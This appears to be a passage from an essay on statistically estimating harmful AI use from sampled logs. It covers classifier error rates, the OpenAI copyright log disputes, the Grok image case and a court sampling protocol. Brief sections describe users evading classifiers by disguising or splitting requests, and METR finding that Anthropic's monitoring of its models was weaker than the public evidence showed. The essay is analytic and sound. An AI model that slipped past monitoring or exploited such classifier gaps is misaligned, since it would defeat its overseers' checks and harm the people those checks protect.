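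They then checked the discussions that the second program had not picked. Of 4,800 that the model had called harmless, four were toxic (0.083%, with an interval of 0.023% to 0.213%). At that rate, the roughly 122,000 such discussions would contain about 100 further misses, with a range of about 30 to 260. The published share of 0.76% is therefore probably a little low, and the true figure could be close to 1%.

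The researchers spent about half a minute on each discussion. At that pace, one person could review 10,000 unflagged conversations in about two weeks of full-time work, which would be a small burden for a large developer. But chatbot conversations are often longer than the GitHub discussions in the collection, which had a median length of only 41 words.

Reviewers can save effort by reading more of the conversations that a classifier scores as risky, then giving each of those less weight in the total. Dobi and colleagues report that sampling this way raised the proportion of violations in Pinterest's samples by 6 to 11 times. In their simulation it also narrowed the interval by about 46%, but relying too heavily on the scores made it almost three times as wide. The method still leaves uncertainty about the conversations with the lowest scores. Suppose reviewers concentrate on the 20,000 riskiest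 unflagged conversations, read only 5,000 of the other 974,105, and find no harmful ones among those 5,000. By the rule of three, the group of 974,105 could still contain about 580 harmful conversations.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure directly because true cases are scarce. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) sampled both flagged and unflagged records of AI agents at work to find more true violations. The researchers still struggled to reach their target of 100, and their sensitivity estimates had wide uncertainty intervals.

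### Reviewers who disagree

In the two-pile example, the best estimate of 99 missed cases rests on one reviewer's judgment of one conversation, because each conversation in the unflagged sample stands for 99. If a colleague overrules that judgment, the estimate drops to zero. Wrongly calling harmless conversations harmful can distort the estimate more. A reviewer who does this for one harmless conversation in 1,000 will find about ten false cases in the unflagged sample, which adds roughly 1,000 to the total and doubles it.

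Reviewers agree least about doubtful conversations, which matter most to the count. Rahman and colleagues measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two reviewers scored 0.978 on ordinary discussions but 0.78 on those the second program found doubtful. They also saw the model's label and explanation while reading the doubtful cases, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. A court should prefer reviewers who don't know how the classifier labeled a conversation or which group it came from.

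Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three human reviewers caught about 3 percentage points more violations than a single reviewer, with fewer false flags. They also found that, in one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 points fewer violations than a single trained reviewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 points more but also flagged more harmless posts. Newer models have replaced both, but two experts who choose different models may still get noticeably different shares from the same logs.

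Adding reviewers cannot settle a disagreement about what counts as harm. If two clinicians disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was good, a third would not show which of them is right. It is more honest to report two shares, one counting only conversations that every reviewer calls harmful and the other counting those that at least one reviewer calls harmful.

### Disguised requests, other languages and new abuse

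Sampling finds only harm that a reader can recognize. A person who presents a scam letter as dialogue for a novel may fool both the classifier and the reviewer, and every formula above then counts that conversation as harmless. The true share is therefore higher than the estimate, and no sample of the text can show by how much.

Users can also split a request. A fraudster might spread a scheme over ten conversations that each look innocent alone. A random sample of 10,000 from a million conversations would include two or more of those ten less than half a percent of the time, so a reviewer would almost never see the pattern. Reading whole accounts would reveal it, but would make the estimate less precise, as described earlier.

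Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, measured how poorly an automated check can detect problems spread over several turns of a conversation. Their company runs an agent that takes food and drink orders, and a language model scores its conversations. In one batch, human readers found nine recurring problems, and the automated check had caught two of them. In another, the check passed all 100 conversations, though people confirmed 23 defects in them. The Rogan-Gladen formula cannot correct the results of a check that never flags anything, because sensitivity is then zero and specificity is 100%, which makes the formula zero divided by zero.

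Bad design was part of the cause. In a later set of 220 conversations, the scoring model noted a suspected fault in 125, but none counted as a failure because the company had not connected the model's scores to the pass-or-fail result. Anyone who asks a developer for flags should therefore also ask for the classifier's notes and scores.

Error rates measured on one group may be wrong for another. Edwards and colleagues point out that when a test's accuracy depends on some characteristic of the people tested, sensitivity and specificity have to vary with it. Language is likely to be one such characteristic. Suppose that 900,000 of the million conversations in the earlier example are in English and 100,000 are in other languages, and that 0.1% of each group is harmful. The classifier's specificity is 99.5% in English but 98.5% in the other languages, because its makers tested it less in those.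 It flags 6,894 conversations, and a correction that uses the English error rates gives a harmful share of 0.21%, more than double the true share. If the company published shares by language, speakers of the other languages would appear far more abusive than they are. Separate samples for each language would fix this, but each sample needs thousands of conversations.

A classifier's measured sensitivity can also go out of date, because developers usually measure it on abuse they already know about. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the old kinds of scam, but half of this year's scams are a new kind, of which it catches 30%. Its real sensitivity is 60%. In the example, it flags 5,595 conversations, and a correction that still assumes 90% sensitivity gives a share of 0.066%, a third too low. The reported share would fall because criminals had found a way around the classifier.

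Rahman and colleagues tested ToxiShield, a program that detects toxic comments among programmers, on 5,000 discussions they had checked by hand. ToxiShield had outperformed earlier tools on its own data, but on this new material it scored 0.148, where 1 means finding every toxic discussion with no false flags. It often mistook ordinary frustration for toxicity. The researchers' own system scored 0.972, but the comparison favors that system because the 5,000 came from discussions it had already classified as easy.

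Dobi and colleagues also warn that the labeling model can change when its supplier updates it, and that policies change too. Pinterest records the model and policy versions behind each published figure, sends a random part of the daily sample to human reviewers, and sometimes relabels old samples under a new policy to keep the figures comparable. A developer that has not done this cannot show that a year-to-year fall in its harmful share reflects a change in how people used the product.

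## Checking the developer's figures

The methods for estimating a rare share work only for someone who can read the conversations. A claimant or regulator often sees only the result, calculated by a company that would like it to be low. In September 2026 OpenAI told a federal court in New York that its expert had searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the articles of the publishers suing it and found word-for-word copying in 24. The publishers could check that figure because OpenAI had given them the same conversations, but only under a court order.

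### Search hits or the whole sample

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They object to OpenAI training its models on their articles and allege that ChatGPT repeats those articles to users. To learn how often, they asked in May 2025 for a sample of 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. In July the publishers asked the court for 120 million, then accepted the 20 million while reserving the right to ask for more. They chose the conversations themselves from a list OpenAI supplied.

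In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to hand over far less, according to its brief that December (OpenAI, 2025). The two sides would search the sample for agreed terms and for strings of words that also appear in the publishers' articles (n-gram matching). The publishers would receive the matching conversations and, for the rest, only information such as the labels that OpenAI's classifiers had assigned. The publishers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were specifically relevant, which is 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

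OpenAI had a good privacy argument. Its software removed names and contact details, but an account of someone's illness or immigration problem is still private without the name. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users under anonymous labels, and *Times* reporters identified one of them. The court had also let the *Times* withhold its staff's chatbot logs.

On November 7, 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, nevertheless ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She refused to reconsider on December 3, and Judge Sidney Stein affirmed both orders on January 5, 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he thought Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, citing the reduced size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties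 may use the material. Data Privacy + Security Insider reports that he found no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

Wang found that conversations with no copied text are relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for and whether that use harms the market for news. OpenAI told Stein that its defenses rest in part on ChatGPT being used mostly for purposes unrelated to the plaintiffs' works. Having made that argument, it could not reasonably expect the publishers to accept its description of those purposes without checking it.

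OpenAI did not present that argument as the Betamax rule, although it sounds similar. Its December 2025 brief mentions a "vast array of non-infringing uses" while discussing fair use, and does not cite the Betamax case. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites the case once, for the separate point that copying factual works is easier to excuse. OpenAI therefore offers the large share of lawful uses as evidence of fair use, which the defendant normally has to prove, and does not rely on a separate rule that substantial lawful use is enough.

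The whole sample also lets the publishers look for copying that a search would miss. An expert who receives only the hits cannot check the conversations the search did not flag. Data Privacy + Security Insider similarly argues that if one side runs the search tool and sets the matching rules, the other cannot test whether the results are complete. Under OpenAI's proposal, the publishers might have received a few dozen conversations and would have had to take OpenAI's word that the denominator was 20 million.

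Reports differ on what share of OpenAI's stored conversations the sample represents. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) gives 0.5%, which would mean 4 billion stored conversations, but the same article, like Wang, puts the total at tens of billions. The sample would be 0.1% of 20 billion conversations or 0.05% of 40 billion, so its share of everything stored is 0.1% or less. The 0.5% may refer to a smaller pool or contain a misplaced decimal point. The share has almost no effect on the precision of estimates from the sample.

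### The arithmetic of 24 in 20 million

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, bringing the total, with the original sample, to 108 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the additional conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block "regurgitation", the lawyers' word for a model repeating text it was trained on. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered.

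In its September brief, OpenAI compared its expert's rate with the rates the publishers' experts found, and called them "similarly minute". The last two columns of the table below convert each rate into a number of conversations.

| Whose expert | Reported rate | In 20 million | In 108 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 | 130 |
| *New York Times* and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 22 | 119 |
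| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 | 22 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 | 8.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 | 2.2 |

The Intercept's rate would amount to 0.4 of a conversation in 20 million, so it cannot be a share of the 20 million. It would fit two cases in 108 million. The *Times* figure can't be a share of the 108 million, because PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that all the experts' opening reports together alleged only 68 regurgitations in that many conversations. So the rates appear to have different denominators. They probably have different numerators too, since an expert for The Intercept would naturally look for Intercept articles. Such rates should be added together, and they do not confirm one another.

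The addition makes little difference here. Even 68 cases in 108 million is only 0.00006%, and no plausible correction brings the rate near one in a thousand. In the authors' part of the litigation, MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that copied book text appears in at most 0.00007% of conversations. The two sides' experts nearly agree on the rate of verbatim copying in the surviving conversations.

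Even a tiny rate can mean many cases when the total is large. The sample contained 24 cases, which gives a 95% range of about 15 to 36. If OpenAI stored 20 billion conversations, the same rate implies that roughly 15,000 to 36,000 of them repeat the publishers' text. The copies in the sample were short, however, and the longest that OpenAI reports were 29 and 43 words.

If 24 of the 68 cases came from the original sample, the other 44 came from the 88 million older conversations, a rate of 0.00005%. That is less than half the rate in the original sample, although the older conversations were not filtered. One possible reason is that the 88 million were not a random sample. The publishers describe them as two sets, of 78 million and 10 million, that OpenAI had assembled for its own tests and that included no conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages. OpenAI had told the court that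 they were unrepresentative. Adding them made the denominator five times larger without making the estimate more reliable.

OpenAI's expert also tried to make the models copy. He submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.0044%, about 37 times the rate in the logs. The real limit is higher, because the outputs came in batches of nearly 100 about the same article. If the article is the unit, zero in 710 is compatible with regurgitation of up to 0.4% of articles, or about 46,000 of the 10.8 million at issue. The true figure may be close to zero, but the study is weaker evidence than 68,000 independent outputs would be.

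In a harder test, the expert used more than 9,400 prompts designed to extract text from 19 articles, and extracted an average of 2.3% of their content. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and extracted some text from fewer than 2.6% of the works they tested for. OpenAI presented that as a small share. If the proportion were 2.6% for the *Times* alone, that would be about 157,000 of its six million articles. Unlike the logs, a test like this measures what the models can be made to do rather than what users got.

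The figure of 24 also leaves out summaries. OpenAI argues that retelling the facts in an article does not infringe, and Stein has ruled that works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. OpenAI also treats copying during web browsing as a separate question. The figure therefore does not show how often people use ChatGPT in place of a newspaper.

### Conversations missing from the sample

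In a July 2026 motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, the publishers, filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), allege that the company spoiled the sample before they received it. They say it deleted and replaced over a million of the conversations they had chosen, about 5%, and replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error". They put the total at 10%, or over two million. But 731,402 is 3.7% of the sample, so the total is nearer 9% unless the deleted group was larger than 5%.

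If a tenth of the chosen conversations had disappeared, and those had contained copied text ten times as often as the others, the true rate would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the measured one, or about 46 cases in 20 million instead of 24. To reach even the 200 relevant conversations that the publishers had once expected, the missing tenth would need to contain copied text about 74 times as often as the rest. Replacing the missing conversations therefore does not threaten the conclusion that verbatim copying is rare.

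Deletions made before the sample was drawn are more worrying, because the sample could not include conversations that no longer existed. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer conversations that users had deleted or held in temporary mode, and nearly all the logs of its API. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright. Nobody can estimate the effect of these deletions from the chats that remain. But an order that preserved everything would keep conversations that people had reason to think were gone, and OpenAI publicly attacked Wang's May 2025 preservation order on that ground.

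The sample OpenAI delivered in December 2025 contained 19 billion redactions made by its software. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived on January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. According to the publishers, it still blacked out some of their names and web domains, which they would use as search terms.

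The most serious allegation is that OpenAI misled the court by saying that it had no tool for searching its logs for the publishers' articles and that building one would take a long time. The publishers say that an OpenAI employee's testimony in April 2026 revealed that the company had already built search tools, and had a set of 78 million conversations with personal details removed by June 2023. Outsiders cannot judge this well because the public version blacks out most of the testimony, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. OpenAI has answered that the publishers are trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

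The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of their articles. Barring OpenAI from using a sample it damaged is proportionate if the allegations are true. The finding on regurgitation would go much further, since the publishers' own experts found so little of it in the surviving logs. The publishers have a better case on web browsing, because their expert thinks the replacements left too few relevant conversations, and the 88 million do not help there.

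In March, Wang postponed a decision on sanctions. In September, the publishers asked for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, over outputs, but held back the equivalent claims against OpenAI until the court rules on the July motion. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, which lists filings and orders up to the end of October, includes no ruling on that motion.

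The publishers' evidence has needed checking as well. OpenAI says the publishers' lawyers did not disclose that they had funded one of the main studies the publishers cited, and that the publishers withdrew it after the court granted OpenAI's motion in October 2026. Both sides should disclose any funding of their experts from the start.

### Concord and the size of a sample

Wang had supported her order with a ruling in a California case. Concord and other music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics in Claude's answers, and disagreed with it over how many pairs of prompts and outputs it should produce. In May 2025 Susan van Keulen, a magistrate judge, ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million. In a letter to the New York court, OpenAI (2025) objected that Anthropic had itself offered that many, without filtering for relevance, so van Keulen never had to decide whether search hits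 would be enough. OpenAI was right about that, and the California case is a weak precedent for overriding a privacy objection.

It is more useful on sample size. The table applies two rates from the OpenAI case to three sample sizes and gives the margin of error as a share of the estimate.

| Sample | Cases if the rate is 0.001% | Margin | Cases if the rate is 0.00012% | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
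| 5 million | 50 | ±28% | 6 | about ±80% |
| 20 million | 200 | ±14% | 24 | about ±40% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | ±6% | 144 | ±17% |

The right sample size depends on its purpose. A sample of 5 million is enough to find out whether copying is common, but a party that wants to calculate damages, or to compare one year or model with another, has a fair reason to ask for 120 million.

Anthropic supported its position on the sample with a declaration by Olivia Chen, one of its data scientists, who cited an article in a statistics journal. The music publishers could not find the article. It was real, but the citation had the wrong title and authors because Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format it and had not caught the mistakes. Van Keulen struck out the paragraph that relied on the article and held the error against the declaration as a whole.

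The false reference did not affect the statistics, which anyone with the formula could recalculate. But judges have to trust experts on points they cannot check themselves, and a false reference is one of the few errors a non-expert can catch. Opposing parties should look up every source an expert cites before arguing about the mathematics.

### Pictures that real users received

A party that cannot get logs often runs its own tests on the product, as both sides did with ChatGPT. *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which the High Court in London decided in November 2025, shows the limits of that approach. Getty, a picture agency, sued for trademark infringement, complaining that the image model Stable Diffusion sometimes put Getty's watermarks on the pictures it produced. Getty's lawyers had generated examples, but Stability replied that ordinary users would not write prompts like the lawyers'.

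In Getty's claim over Stable Diffusion, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith considered whether anyone in Britain had received a watermarked image in ordinary use. She accepted that some users of early versions had. For later versions, Getty could not identify a single real user in the country who had, and that part of its claim failed. She described the infringement she did find as historic and extremely limited in scope. No one could tell her how often watermarks had appeared, partly because people can download Stable Diffusion and run it themselves. She did not need a percentage to decide whether infringement had happened, but a claimant seeking substantial damages would need one.

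Outsiders had a better opportunity to check Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because it posted its images publicly. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X were asking it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. It classed about 65% as sexualized, which implies about 3 million in total. It also found 101 that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000.

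The sampling was sound. With 20,000 images, the margin of error on the 65% figure is only 0.7 percentage points. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on 101 cases. It ranges from about 19,000 to 28,000, and even the lower end is appalling.

The group's definition is more open to dispute. It counted people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing and did not look at the prompts, so it could not tell whether the person had consented or whether the original photograph was already revealing. The *New York Times*, in its own analysis over nine days, counted only sexualized images of women and estimated that they made up 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million. The two estimates differ by 24 percentage points mainly because they count different things, so a larger sample would not bring them closer.

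Neither estimate covers pictures that people made in Grok's own app or website and never posted. The harmful share of those could be higher, since people may be bolder in private, or lower if they mostly make ordinary pictures such as birthday cards. Only xAI has those records. It responded to reporters with an automated message dismissing the media, which does not rebut findings from a random sample. In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. That matters for what a court should order in future, but it does not change the count for those eleven days.

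The Grok count is the closest equivalent for an AI service to Waterman's study of LimeWire, and it was possible only because the outputs were public. If xAI wanted to contest the 65%, it could easily draw its own sample and use its logs to separate edits of strangers' photographs from other pictures. A company that can do this should carry the burden of producing a better estimate.

### Who may see the logs

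Most AI conversations are private, so someone has to decide who may see them to check the figures. In the New York case, the publishers' lawyers and experts may search the 20 million conversations, under controls that OpenAI says stop them from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. To inspect OpenAI's training data, they had to work in a single room in San Francisco, on laptops that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI says that the publishers had asked for the change in setup that caused this, and that they only had to run the searches again. Such disputes are likely whenever one party controls the workspace that the other has to use.

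Outside auditors are one alternative, and the US government has begun to ask for them. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and engage outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements the voluntary commitments in the White House accord of September 29. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so auditors may have to start work before they know what the controls should look like.

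Auditors who check a company's controls may not check its figures. A firm could confirm that OpenAI has a team for detecting fraud, and that the team follows its procedures, without reading a sample of conversations to see how much fraud the team misses. To check the share of uses that are harmful, an auditor needs access to unflagged conversations and the freedom to publish a number the company dislikes. A company that hires and can dismiss its auditor has some influence over both.

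Access to unpublished evidence can change an outside reviewer's assessment of a developer's claims. Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), by a research group that evaluates AI systems, gave the same conclusion as its best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public persuaded METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

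Anthropic's report covers how models behave and doesn't estimate what share of uses are harmful. The same difficulty applies to such estimates, though, because a company chooses which examples to publish. Anyone who read only the public version would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR the rest, since a company that showed nobody would have avoided the criticism.

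### A protocol both sides could accept

A court can get a usable figure even if the two sides in a lawsuit don't trust each other. This procedure draws on the cases above. Suppose the woman in the earlier example, who found fake nudes of herself online, persuades a judge to order a count from the image-editing service.

The judge first fixes the definitions, before anyone has seen the data. The order might cover pictures the service produced in March, and count as harmful any sexual picture of a real person who did not agree to it. It should also specify how to classify pictures of people in bikinis, of celebrities, and of people whose consent nobody can establish. Otherwise each party will pick the definition that suits it once the results are in, and they will argue over whether the harmful share is 41% or 65%.

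The company has to preserve the logs from the day of the order. Keeping everything would expose millions of uninvolved people, so the judge can let it freeze a large random set, for example 200,000 pictures with the requests that led to them, and go on deleting the rest. Without such a freeze in OpenAI's case, conversations disappeared between the day the publishers chose them and the day they received them, and the parties have spent months arguing over whether that was deliberate.

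A neutral expert then draws the sample. The company first lists every picture by number and gives the court the total, along with a hash of the list, which would change if anyone later altered an entry. The expert then publishes the random numbers that select the sample. Neither side can steer the draw, because the company submits the list before it knows the numbers and the claimant never sees the list. If a selected picture is missing, the expert records it as missing and does not replace it. Without a neutral draw, a low share of harmful pictures proves very little, since the company may have left some out, and a high share proves little if the claimant found the pictures on public forums.

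Reviewers for both sides label the same pictures without knowing which ones the company's classifier flagged or how the other side labeled them. Reviewers who know the classifier's answer tend to agree with it, and if only one side labels, the judge can't tell how much the result depends on who did the labeling. For example, if each side reviews the same 10,000 pictures, the woman's reviewers might call 45 harmful and the company's 25, with 22 on both lists. The expert would then report that both sides called 0.22% of the pictures harmful and that at least one side called 0.48% harmful. The pictures should stay on a machine that the neutral expert controls, with faces blurred where the reviewers don't need to see them.

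The company may use a classifier for the months that nobody sampled, provided it publishes the classifier's error rates on the pictures both sides labeled and the number of pictures behind each rate. At shares this small, an unreported error of 0.1 percentage points on harmless pictures could account for half of the result. A company that will not disclose error rates should have to rely on the hand count.

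The neutral expert keeps the frozen set, the random numbers and every label until the last appeal is over, so that another expert who doubts the 0.48% can examine the 26 disputed pictures herself.
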